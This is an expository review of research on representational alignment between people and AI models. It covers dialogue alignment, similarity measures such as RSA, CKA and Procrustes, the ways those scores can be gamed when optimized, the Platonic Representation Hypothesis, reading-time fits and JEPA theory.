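Pickering and Garrod have the best-known account of dialogue as alignment. Hearing a word or a sentence structure makes a person more likely to use it, an effect called priming. Copying at one level encourages copying at others, and eventually the two speakers have similar mental models of the situation they are discussing. Plenty of evidence supports the copying, which extends to accent and speech rate. If priming produces most of the alignment, then alignment is close to automatic and needs no special motive.

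Priming has trouble explaining why descriptions shrink in repeated reference games, though. "The upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" can become "martini" within three to six repetitions. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From partners to populations* that priming should make partners repeat the long description. People also shorten their descriptions when the listener can't speak and can only signal success or failure, which leaves no words to copy. If the signals show repeated errors, the descriptions stay long.

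Hawkins and colleagues instead treat naming as a series of guesses about what words mean to a particular partner. Suppose a speaker wants a listener to choose a square over a circle, and has two words that each have a 55% chance of meaning "square" to this listener. Saying one word will mislead the listener 45% of the time. If the speaker says both, both mean "square" 30% of the time, and the listener chooses correctly. Both mean "circle" 20% of the time, and the listener is misled. The other 50% of the time the words conflict, so the listener ignores them and guesses. Saying both words therefore cuts the risk of misleading the listener from 45% to 20%.

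The extra word costs effort, so the speaker chooses the utterance $u$ with the highest score:

$$U(u) = (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log L(\text{square} \mid u)\big] - w\,c(u)$$

$L$ is the probability that the listener gives to the square after hearing $u$, averaged over what the words might mean to this listener. The cost $c(u)$ is the number of words, and $w$, which was 0.24 in the simulations, sets how much effort matters. If we assume that a misled listener still gives the square a 1% chance, the scores are:

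| Speaker's confidence in each word | One word | Both words |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | −1.81 | −1.45 |
| 95% | −0.41 | −0.54 |

At first, saying both words scores higher. Each time the listener picks the square, the speaker becomes more confident in both words, and once that confidence passes roughly 89%, a single word scores higher. Whichever word the speaker happens to keep then becomes the name. Without a penalty for each word ($w = 0$), saying both would score higher as long as there was any doubt. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for language models' long descriptions.

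A speaker who meets a new partner can't tell whether "martini" is what people in general call the shape or only what the last partner called it. The model therefore represents meanings at two levels, the individual partner and the community. It predicts that speakers will go back to longer descriptions with a second partner, but will start with shorter ones as more partners understand the same name. Both levels are needed for this prediction, because speakers with one vocabulary for everybody would never go back to longer descriptions, and speakers who kept each partner entirely separate would start from scratch every time.

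To test this, Hawkins and colleagues ran an online experiment with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three in turn. Partners used a chat box to describe and identify four abstract shapes, and earned a bonus for correct answers. Descriptions got shorter over the rounds with each partner and longer again when the partner changed, but each new pairing started with shorter descriptions than the one before. Only the two-level model predicted all three effects. People who weren't currently playing together also came to use more of the same words.

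This is good evidence that people align, and some evidence that they don't need a drive to align. The model's score rewards the speaker for getting the listener to pick the right shape and for saving effort, but not for resembling the listener. In the earlier notation, the speaker improves $\hat{w}_t$, the estimate of what the partner means, and keeps a separate estimate for each partner. People's return to longer descriptions suggests that they do this too, rather than simply overwriting their own vocabulary with the pair's.

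### Do good partners match?

Tison and Poirier (2021) go further in *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication*, a reply to *A World unto Itself*. They argue that the purpose of communication is to coordinate action, and that matching mental states is only sometimes a means to it. When two people carry a couch, they must lift it together, but then one walks forwards while the other walks backwards, so each needs to expect different movements. Orders are also a problem for the alignment view. A mother who tells her son to tie his shoes isn't satisfied if he only comes to share her wish that they be tied, because she wants them tied and will do it herself if he can't.

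Experiments support part of this. In joint tasks, pairs who matched on the vocabulary the task required did better, while pairs who copied each other's words indiscriminately did worse. Another study found that looking at the same places can lower performance. On the alignment view, it is hard to say when two people are aligned enough. Tison and Poirier say that the goal of the joint task determines this.

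A defender can reply that the couch movers do share a plan to get the couch through the door. Tison and Poirier answer that, once the plan is settled, much of the talk ("go forward, not backward") is about managing the differences. They are probably right that not all communication is for alignment, but the movers still have to agree on where the door is and what "forward" means for the instructions to be useful. Tomasello holds that collaboration needs both a shared goal and an understanding of each partner's different role.

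The criticism is therefore stronger against matching intentions and plans than against matching concepts. It also raises a practical difficulty for training a system to resemble its partner. A surgeon and an anaesthetist need to mean the same thing by "stable", but they should be watching different things, so penalising every difference between them would make them a worse team.

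## How can one tell whether two systems represent things alike?

An alignment loss needs a formula for the mismatch, written above as δ. Suppose researchers show the same pictures to a model and to a person in a scanner. This produces two tables of numbers, $V$ for the model and $W$ for the person. Both have one row per picture, but their columns don't correspond. The model might have 4,000 units and the scan 900 locations, and no unit has an obvious counterpart in the brain. The usual scores handle this problem in different ways, and each ignores something as a result.

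### Comparing distances

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher computes the distance between every pair of pictures within each system, then correlates the two lists of distances. This doesn't require matching the columns of one system's data to the columns of the other's.

Dog, wolf, cat and sofa make six pairs. Suppose that people and two models rank them like this, from most similar (1) to least similar (6):

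| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog – wolf | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| dog – cat | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| wolf – cat | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| cat – sofa | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| dog – sofa | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| wolf – sofa | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Model A differs from people only in swapping two neighbouring pairs. Model B groups things by whether they are found indoors. A common way to compare such lists is Spearman's rank correlation, where $d$ is the difference between two ranks and $m$ is the number of pairs:

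$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

For model A, the squared differences add up to 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. For model B, they add up to 9 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 16 + 0 = 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/210 = 0.03. Model B organises the four items in a sensible way that people also know about, but a model with random distances would get about the same score on average.

This version of RSA uses only ranks, so it ignores how large the distances are. It also can't serve as a loss, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves every rank unchanged. Sucholutsky and colleagues list the Pearson correlation between distances as an alternative that varies smoothly.

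### Rotating, stretching and regressing

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables of similarities, but it measures similarity by multiplying two pictures' coordinates together and adding up the results, after shifting every column to average zero. Its usual, linear form is

$$\text{CKA}(V,W) = \frac{\lVert V^\top W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert V^\top V\rVert_F\,\lVert W^\top W\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating either space, reflecting it or enlarging it evenly makes no difference to the score. Stretching it in one direction does. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who proposed the measure in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, had a reason for stopping there. A score that ignored every reversible linear change, stretching included, could not measure anything meaningful when a network has more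 units than there are pictures.

Procrustes distance looks for the rotation $Q$, with reflections allowed, that brings one space as close as possible to the other, and reports the angle that remains:

$$d(V,W) = \min_{Q}\ \arccos\frac{\langle V,\,WQ\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If one table has fewer columns, columns of zeros make up the difference. Researchers often convert the angle to a score, $1 - 2d/\pi$, which is 1 for a perfect match. Procrustes distance ignores the same changes as linear CKA, but it gives more weight to the smaller differences between items.

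An encoding model is a regression that predicts each column of the brain data from the model's units:

$$\min_{B}\ \lVert W - VB\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert B\rVert_F^2$$

The second term keeps the weights $B$ from growing too large. The score is how well the fitted weights predict responses to pictures that the regression has not seen. An encoding model ignores any difference that a regression can undo, and it tests only whether the network can predict the brain, not the reverse. A network that encodes everything the brain encodes, and much else, can therefore still score perfectly.

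Sucholutsky and colleagues describe a case where regression and RSA give nearly opposite answers. One system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression treats the systems as identical because each contains both signals, while RSA treats them as very different because the distances between items depend mostly on A in one system and mostly on B in the other. Both answers are correct. Regression is useful for comparing which signals the systems encode, and RSA for comparing which signals they emphasise.

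### Asking people for the odd one out

Odd-one-out judgments can be used to compare people with models without a brain scanner. A person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. For the model, the odd one out is the item left over when the two with the most similar representations are paired. The score is the proportion of triplets in which the person and the model agree, and random guessing would score one third.

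The four items above make four triplets. If people choose according to their ranking, model A agrees with them on all four and model B on none. For example, given dog, cat and sofa, people leave out the sofa and model B leaves out the cat. The test therefore misses model A's swap, and model B does worse than guessing even though its RSA score is close to zero. Each judgment records only which pair is closest, so revealing anything finer takes many triplets.

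For the two toy networks in the first section, which differ only in the stretched household coordinate, the five scores are:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.83 |
| Procrustes score | 0.75 |
| Encoding model, no penalty (R²) | 1.00 |
| Odd-one-out agreement | 0 out of 1 |

A regression with two coordinates can fit almost anything when there are only three items, but this fit would stay perfect however many items we added.

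### How high can a score go?

A correlation of 0.6 between a model and a brain might be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how noisy the recordings are. The same person looking at the same picture twice produces two different recordings. If those recordings correlate at 0.64, even a model that predicted the person's true response exactly would correlate with either one at only about √0.64 = 0.8. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and a score of 0.6 is 75% of it. Judgments have a ceiling too. If seven people in ten choose the same answer, a model that always gives one answer can't agree with more than 70% of them.

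*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers report a second ceiling, how well one brain matches another after correcting for noise. It is typically lower than the first because brains differ by more than noise. Under the paper's proposed test, a model counts as brain-like if its distances from a group of brains are statistically indistinguishable from those brains' distances from one another, and if its behaviour passes a similar test.

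By this standard, some older benchmarks leave models little room to improve. For common sets of pictures, models match a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, about 90% as well as another macaque's does. For the dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best models are still a much poorer match than another animal's. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers need new benchmarks more than small gains on the old ones.

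A weakness of the test is that a model can pass because there are too few animals. With three monkeys, there are three pairs of monkeys and three comparisons between model and monkey. A standard rank test on three numbers against three can't produce a p-value below 0.05, however bad the model is. Feather and colleagues also require that the model's distances not be systematically larger, which should catch the worst cases. But samples this small are used in practice. Brain-Score, a leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they predict brain and behavioural data, relied on three monkeys in all for its comparison with inferior temporal cortex, according to Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*.

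Some tests of human-likeness don't involve people. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. They agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time on average. On one benchmark, about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scored 95% on that benchmark would often answer differently from people.

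### Which model is most like a brain?

The choice of similarity score can determine which model ranks highest. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, compared small networks with recordings from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Different scores ranked the networks differently. The networks also did well by some scores but not by others when compared with altered copies of the monkeys' data. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, report that scores give conflicting results on a more basic question, whether two networks that differ only in their random starting values learn similar representations.

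Changing the data can matter as much as changing the score. Bowers and colleagues found that two Brain-Score benchmarks for the same early visual area correlated at only 0.42 across models. One network scored 0.783 on the first, in the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, outside the top 110. They also cite evidence that untrained networks, which can't recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. One possible reason is that a regression predicts better when the network has more independent directions, whether or not the brain uses anything like them.

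One name can also refer to several different scores. Cloos and colleagues have collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages, including at least 12 variants of CKA, and Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that the choice of variant can change the result greatly. Scores also depend on the number of images used. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA became stable with 10,000 images, while a version focused on each image's near neighbours needed 30,000.

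Odd-one-out data have the same problem if researchers first adjust each model to fit them. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted a linear transformation of each of many networks to a large set of human odd-one-out judgments. It then used one fitted network to generate artificial judgments and tested how well each network predicted them. The best-fitting network wasn't always the one that had generated the judgments. Fitting makes the networks' predictions more alike, so a network's lead over the others is weaker evidence that its representation is right.

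Researchers who only want to measure alignment can address the limits of any single score by reporting several and stating what each leaves out. Training on alignment requires choosing a loss, even if it combines several scores, and that choice determines what counts as "human-like" for the model.

### When the score becomes the target

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, started with a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 85.9% accuracy. They trained it further with a loss much like the one in the first section. One term kept the network's outputs the same, and the other pushed the CKA scores between its layers towards values they chose. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy stayed at about 85.5% either way. They also made the grid of scores between layers form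 recognisable pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

When they looked at how one network had done this, they found that it had moved a group of photographs from a single class far off in one direction. Their mathematics explains why this works. Take two identical copies of a representation of $n$ pictures and, in one copy, move a single picture $x$ further and further away. CKA between the copies approaches

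$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{\text{mean}\,\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is roughly the number of dimensions that the representation really uses. With 10,000 pictures, 100 dimensions and a picture of typical length, that is about 0.001, although 9,999 pictures haven't moved. The rest of the network may not notice, because the next layer can simply give the direction of the shift no weight. The same weakness can push the score up. If the same few pictures lie far out in both spaces, they dominate the calculation and CKA is high whatever the other pictures do.

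Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that these changes may never arise in many applications. That is reasonable when CKA is used only for measurement, because nobody is trying to change the score. Training on CKA, however, optimizes the score directly, and in their experiment this led to shifting one class, although nobody had specified that method.

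They could change both sides of the comparison, however, whereas human data are fixed. Cloos and colleagues tested this harder case. They started with random numbers and adjusted them directly to raise their similarity score against recordings from monkeys in five data sets. As the score rose, they checked whether a simple classifier could read from the numbers what it could read from the real recordings, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or to motion.

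No single value counted as a good score on every data set. A Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough on one, while another needed more than 0.8. On the second, CKA could come close to its maximum of 1 even though the data being compared with the recordings carried less information about the monkey's task than the recordings did. Regression had the same problem, in some cases even with a penalty on the weights and a test on unseen conditions.

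The explanation lies in how each score weighs the principal components, which are the directions in which the data vary, ordered from most variation to least. Let $s_i$ be the variance along component $i$. If noise of the same size replaces component $k$, the scores fall to approximately

$$\text{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{s_k^2}{\sum_i s_i^2} \qquad\qquad \cos d \approx 1 - \frac{s_k}{\sum_i s_i}$$

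where $d$ is the Procrustes angle. Imagine a human similarity space with a variance of 9 along the difference between animals and objects, and 1 along the difference between dangerous and harmless. A model that replaced the second distinction with noise would still have a CKA of 1 − 1/82, or 0.99. Its Procrustes score would fall to 0.71. An alignment loss based on CKA would therefore give the model very little reason to learn which animals bite.

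For the data set on which Cloos and colleagues tested this, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA did not guarantee a high Procrustes score. That makes Procrustes the safer target of the two, as far as this evidence goes. Their experiment is a worst case, because they could set every number freely, while a real network has to compute its representation from the picture and do its main task as well. It shows what a high score permits, and training need not end up there. (Oddly, some of the artificial data made the task *easier* to read than the real recordings did, and they couldn't fully explain why.)

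### Two clocks

A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, though their mechanisms have almost nothing in common. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues use this example, from Guest and Martin, to argue that a high prediction score doesn't show that two systems share a mechanism. In a typical comparison, the pictures differ in shape, colour, texture and much else, and researchers average over all these differences to get one score, so they can't tell which features produced the match.

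In the most striking demonstration, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, added a small patch to each of the pictures that other researchers had shown to macaques. The patch's position indicated the picture's category, and categories that evoked similar responses in the monkeys' neurons had patches close together. Networks trained on these pictures came to rely entirely on the patch, and without it they did no better than chance. Yet their RSA match with the monkeys' neurons was as good as that of a normally trained network. The match fell when the patch positions were unrelated to the similarities in the neural responses.

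They had used the monkeys' own data to decide where the patches went, so this experiment shows only that such a match is possible. In a further study, they used only the hierarchy of categories to place a single telltale pixel, near the top of the picture for inanimate things and near the bottom for animate ones. They argue that misleading matches are likely in ordinary data too, since dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture. This is a problem for training on similarity, because if colour and shape give the same distances between the training pictures, the loss can't favour the one that people use.

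In a related argument, Malhotra and Bowers claimed that networks predict inferior temporal cortex largely by processing the backgrounds of pictures. Feather and colleagues reply that this part of the brain itself encodes more than an object's category, so a network that tracks the background may be matching something real. They accept controlled experiments and say that their own test can include them. In a more recent abstract, Bowers adds that reviewers and editors prefer findings of similarity, and that few researchers therefore run tests that would probably expose a false claim (University of Coimbra, *Invited speakers*). In August 2026, Bowers, Feather, Brain-Score co-creator Martin Schrimpf and others organised a debate on the field's methods, according to CCN's *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2026), the programme of a computational neuroscience conference.

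Controlled stimuli can separate features that normally occur together. People shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin say it is a cat, whereas many networks classify it by its texture. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, describes another case, in which swapping the upper and lower parts of an object changes people's answer but not the network's.

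Causal tests go further by changing one thing and observing the effect. A simple example is removing the patch, which ruins one network's performance but not the other's. Davari and colleagues also intervened directly, moving a network's representations. Its classifications hardly changed, so the network did not need the difference that CKA had detected. Researchers can intervene on any unit in a network but only rarely on a human brain, so when the two are compared, the causal evidence usually covers only the network.

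The other response is to use stricter benchmarks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model reproduces the pattern of alignment across brain regions, in addition to its score for any one region. Models that looked equivalent on the usual scores differed sharply on this test. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the usual scores may be enough for choosing a model that predicts brain activity, but not for claiming that the model computes as the brain does. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a method for finding which parts of a network really match brain activity, and a toolkit developers can use to test and improve their models.

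Some evidence suggests that a model tuned to human similarity judgments can fail such tests. *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision* (2025) reports on PerceptNet, a network tuned to correlate as closely as possible with people's judgments of how different two images look. On ten well-established facts about human vision, it matched human behavior less closely than a model that researchers had built by hand from what was known about the visual system. The comparison wasn't quite even, since the hand-built model had some of the right answers built in. Still, PerceptNet had trained on the kind of judgment that an alignment loss would use, and its shortfall appeared only because the researchers tested it on something else.

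## How human-like are the representations that prediction alone produces?

An alignment loss is worth adding only if ordinary training leaves a gap between a model's representations and people's. There is a reasonable argument that better prediction closes this gap by itself. A model can't predict text or pictures well without learning the structure of the world, and people have learned the structure of the same world, so the two should end up with similar representations. If so, developers could just keep training larger models.

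### Do good models end up alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that can do many tasks. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks had representations more similar to one another.

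They also compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each item $i$, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model, $P_i$, and the ten nearest captions in the language model, $C_i$. The score is the average overlap:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|P_i \cap C_i|}{10}$$

Random lists would score about 0.01. The language models that predicted text better scored higher, although most had never seen a picture.

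This is evidence that networks resemble one another. Their resemblance to people is only inferred, on the reasoning that if reality determines the representation, brains should arrive at it too. Huh and colleagues noted an important limit to their own argument, which is that observers with different senses may never fully agree. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

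Part of the trend came from how it was measured. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 80-layer models give 6,400, so the deeper pair tends to have a higher best score by chance. Wide layers also inflate some scores, including CKA. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects. They shuffled the data so that each caption was paired with the wrong picture, repeated the analysis many times, and counted only what exceeded the shuffled scores. After this correction, convergence on CKA and similar scores largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were near neighbours, but not on how far away those neighbours were.

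Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour might now be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so substantial agreement was still possible. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

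Koepke and colleagues also reported that alignment with vision levels off among recent language models as their scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rise. In November, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reported results in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that partly support the trend of alignment rising with ability. Across 21 language models, performance on a general knowledge test correlated with alignment at 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed descriptions that people had written for the purpose. The correlation was still 0.59 when a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so how clean a caption is seems to matter more than how long it is. Skill at mathematics didn't correlate significantly with alignment. The highest overlap between a vision model and a language model exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for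 two models of the same kind. However, these comparisons used 1,024 items, so they don't resolve the objection about coarseness.

Captions leave things out, which complicates all these comparisons. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that correcting for these omissions changes which models rank highest and how to interpret the trends with scale. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue that the mismatch is a property of the data, so larger models won't remove it. They found that vision-language models fail less often when the underlying vision and language representations are better aligned.

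I think this leaves a weaker but still interesting hypothesis. Very different networks separate cars from dogs in similar ways, and people presumably do too. But if a vision model and a language model differ in which cars they represent as most alike, at most one of them can match people on that point. An alignment loss would help most with these finer distinctions.

### Lions, banjos and cars

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared models with people more directly in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*. They tested 77 language models on 128 everyday things, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two items was more similar to a third. The researchers used each model's answers to place the items in a 30-dimensional space, then rotated and rescaled that space to fit one built from 4.7 million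 odd-one-out judgments by 12,340 people, an enlarged version of Hebart's data. A model's score was the share of variance in the human space that its own space explained. Scores ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

The table gives each ingredient's relationship with that score, alone and in a regression that included all the ingredients.

| Ingredient | On its own | With the others included |
|---|---|---|
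| Instruction tuning | Higher alignment | Strongest predictor |
| Width of the embedding and feed-forward layers | Higher | Still higher |
| Length of text the model can take in | Higher | Still higher |
| Number of parameters | Higher (r = 0.45) | No significant effect |
| Amount of training text | Higher (r = 0.33) | No significant effect |
| Training on images as well as text | No effect | Lower |

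Size may still matter. Widening the layers is one of the main ways to add parameters, so the regression can't cleanly separate width from size. The result for images is also uncertain, since few of the models were trained on them. But the comparison counts against the simplest version of the convergence argument, in which scale alone is enough.

Instruction tuning may change a model's concepts, or it may only make the model better at answering questions about them. A pretrained model hasn't been trained to answer questions, so it may represent lions well and still give poor answers about them. Studdiford and colleagues can't rule this out, because they built the models' spaces from answers, not internal activity. The researchers followed four models through successive stages of training and found that alignment rose with supervised fine-tuning and again with training on pairs of preferred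 and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers had less effect. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so at least part of the improvement required no new objective.

Du and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to a language model and to a model that also takes images, covering all 1,854 objects in Hebart's set. They used 4.7 million of the models' judgments to derive 66 dimensions along which the objects differed. People could interpret most of the dimensions, and the objects formed groups much like those in human data. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce recognisably human categories of objects. But both models had been trained further as assistants, so the result doesn't show what prediction alone produces.

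The agreement again looks weaker in the details. Shani and colleagues (2025) compared many language models with data from classic experiments on how people categorise things. The models' categories broadly matched people's, but the models captured typicality poorly, such as people's view that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. They also measured how compactly each set of categories summarised its members and how much detail was lost. By that measure the models were more efficient than people, who seem to keep distinctions that a good compression scheme would discard. People may need those distinctions in other contexts, for instance to work out which bird could have got onto a roof.

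### Better predictions, worse reading times

People read predictable words faster, so psychologists can test a language model by checking whether readers slow down on words to which it gives low probability. The measure of a word's surprise is $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is exactly the next-token loss. In early studies, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. From about 2022, studies with more powerful models found that better prediction went with a worse fit. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, reproduced this rise and fall in two collections of reading data, one of which recorded eye movements.

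Oh and Linzen attribute the gap between models' surprise and readers' surprise to the models' memory. Suppose a model gives the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" a probability of 0.9 and a typical reader gives it 0.02. The model's surprise is 0.11 and the reader's is 3.91. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. In one study, some training on biology and physics textbooks helped a model predict how experts in those subjects read, but too much made its predictions worse, presumably because the model had learned more than the experts knew.

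Models also retain the current text better than people do. When a passage repeats, a model may predict the second copy almost perfectly, but readers speed up much less than this would suggest. People stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, but models predict only mild difficulty, perhaps because they can keep both readings open at once. Weakening a model's access to earlier words usually improves its fit to human reading times.

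This is strong evidence that better prediction doesn't make a model more human-like in every respect. The next-token loss rewards a model for using any information that helps, including information no reader would remember, so successful training will eventually make it better than people at predicting text. It is much weaker evidence about the model's concepts. A model can recall that Elvis was born in Tupelo and still represent wolves as more like dogs than like sofas, as people do. Researchers who study reading want to copy human limits as well as human concepts, but someone who wants a useful assistant probably wants only the concepts, since few users would want it to forget facts like Elvis's birthplace.

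### Stories and an invented language

Around 2021 and 2022, several groups found that they could use the internal activity of language models to predict brain activity in people who were reading or listening. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) reported that models better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity. This correlation suggests, but does not establish, that the brain learns language by predicting words and that training on prediction therefore produces brain-like representations.

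Later controls removed much of the support for this. Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from the Schrimpf study. Brain scans taken close together in time resemble one another, and the earlier analyses had put neighbouring scans in both the training and test data. Under that split, a feature that recorded only closeness in time beat the language models. With a stricter split, sentence length, position and the meanings of individual words explained most of the models' success on scans of people reading short passages, and context added a little more. Antonello and Huth, whom Huh and colleagues cite, argued that the generality of a model's representations matters, not the particular task that produced them.

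Changing the task can help, however. Aw and Toneva (2023) trained language models to summarise stories and found that the models' representations then predicted readers' brain activity better, with the largest gains for the names of characters. Keeping track of the characters matters more for writing a summary than for predicting most next words. But the models learned to summarise by predicting the words of the summaries, so here too the training examples changed but the form of the loss did not.

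*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of objectives. The researchers taught 102 adults Brocanto2, an invented language with 13 words for describing moves in a board game. Learners heard a phrase, judged whether it was grammatical, and found out whether they were right. The researchers scanned the learners on the first of seven days, and also trained small networks of the same design on the language. One network learned to predict the next token, another to label phrases as grammatical or not, and a third to do both.

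The prediction network matched the learners' brains best, even though their task centered on feedback. Of all the networks, it explained the most variation that the others did not, and it matched activity significantly better than they did in 8 of 12 brain networks. The comparison controlled for phrase length and for an untrained network, which addresses some of the earlier problems. When the researchers retrained the prediction network from ten different random starting points, the maps of where it matched the brain correlated at about 0.86, compared with about 0.12 for the feedback network. Another network, which learned the grammar by reinforcement, averaged 96% accuracy but showed no significant match with the brain.

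The network that combined the objectives performed well, generating new grammatical sentences 96% of the time, against 91% for the prediction network, and judging grammar with 97% accuracy. But its representations were closer to those of the feedback network, and it showed additional brain alignment only in early sensory and motor areas. So a second objective can change a model's representations without making them more brain-like overall, even when that objective resembles what people are doing.

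Feedback did help explain differences between learners. Early behaviour predicted how well each person would handle new phrases on day seven, with a correlation of 0.27. Adding brain activity that matched the feedback network raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding activity that matched the prediction network gave no significant improvement. The prediction network seems to capture what the learners had in common, and the feedback network seems to be more informative about who would succeed.

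The networks and the language were tiny, and the prediction network saw only grammatical phrases while the others saw both grammatical and ungrammatical ones. The feedback was also a label for correctness, which is very different from a loss that makes representations more like human ones. Still, the experiment makes it harder to dismiss prediction as the wrong kind of learning.

### The wrong pairs

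Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, accept that prediction leads towards a shared representation but argue that it gets there very inefficiently. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from pairs of inputs that its developer treats as two views of the same thing. In simplified form, the encoder $f$ minimises

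$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert^2 + \Omega(f)$$

The first term brings the embeddings of each pair together. The second prevents collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same embedding and the first term falls to zero.

Suppose a world has a finite number of scenes, each with one photograph and one description. One encoder learns from pairs of photographs and another from pairs of descriptions, and the pairs link the same scenes in both sets. Training the two encoders is then the same mathematical problem in different notation. If its solution is unique apart from rotation, the encoders must learn representations that differ only by a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove this for an idealised world in which training finds the best possible solution.

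Real descriptions also have features that don't come from the scene, such as the writer's choice of words. The paper calls these features nuisance. Two people's captions of one photograph make a good pair because they share the scene but not the wording, while two copies of one caption with different words blanked out make a bad pair because they share both. An encoder has a limited number of directions and uses them for whatever the two views preserve best. If it has five directions, and blanking out words preserves the caption's style with a correlation of 0.8 but the fifth-best-preserved fact about the scene with only 0.5, at least one direction will represent style. Each direction lost this way adds at least 2 to the squared mismatch with any encoder of photographs, on a scale where two unrelated encoders would score 10.

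Next-token prediction enters through a piece of algebra. Write $h(c)$ for the model's embedding of the text so far, and $w_v$ for the vector that its output layer holds for token $v$. If $y$ is the token that came next, the loss is

$$-\log p(y \mid c) = -\,h(c)\cdot w_y + \log \sum_v \exp\big(h(c)\cdot w_v\big)$$

The first term on the right pulls the representation of the preceding text towards that of the next token, and the second prevents collapse. The rewriting is exact and has the form of a JEPA whose pairs are the beginning of a document and its continuation.

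Balestriero and LeCun's inferences from it are less certain, and they call two of the steps heuristic. The first is that the model should waste directions on an author's wording and style, because a text's beginning and its continuation share them. Their proof about wasted directions assumes a single encoder, but next-token prediction uses two, so they treat this as a prediction to test. The second is that two texts become an indirect pair when the same token follows both. A single token carries little information about a scene, so connecting all the descriptions of one scene takes long chains of these links and an enormous amount of text. Common words also connect unrelated scenes. They suggest this is why language models align with vision mainly through scale.

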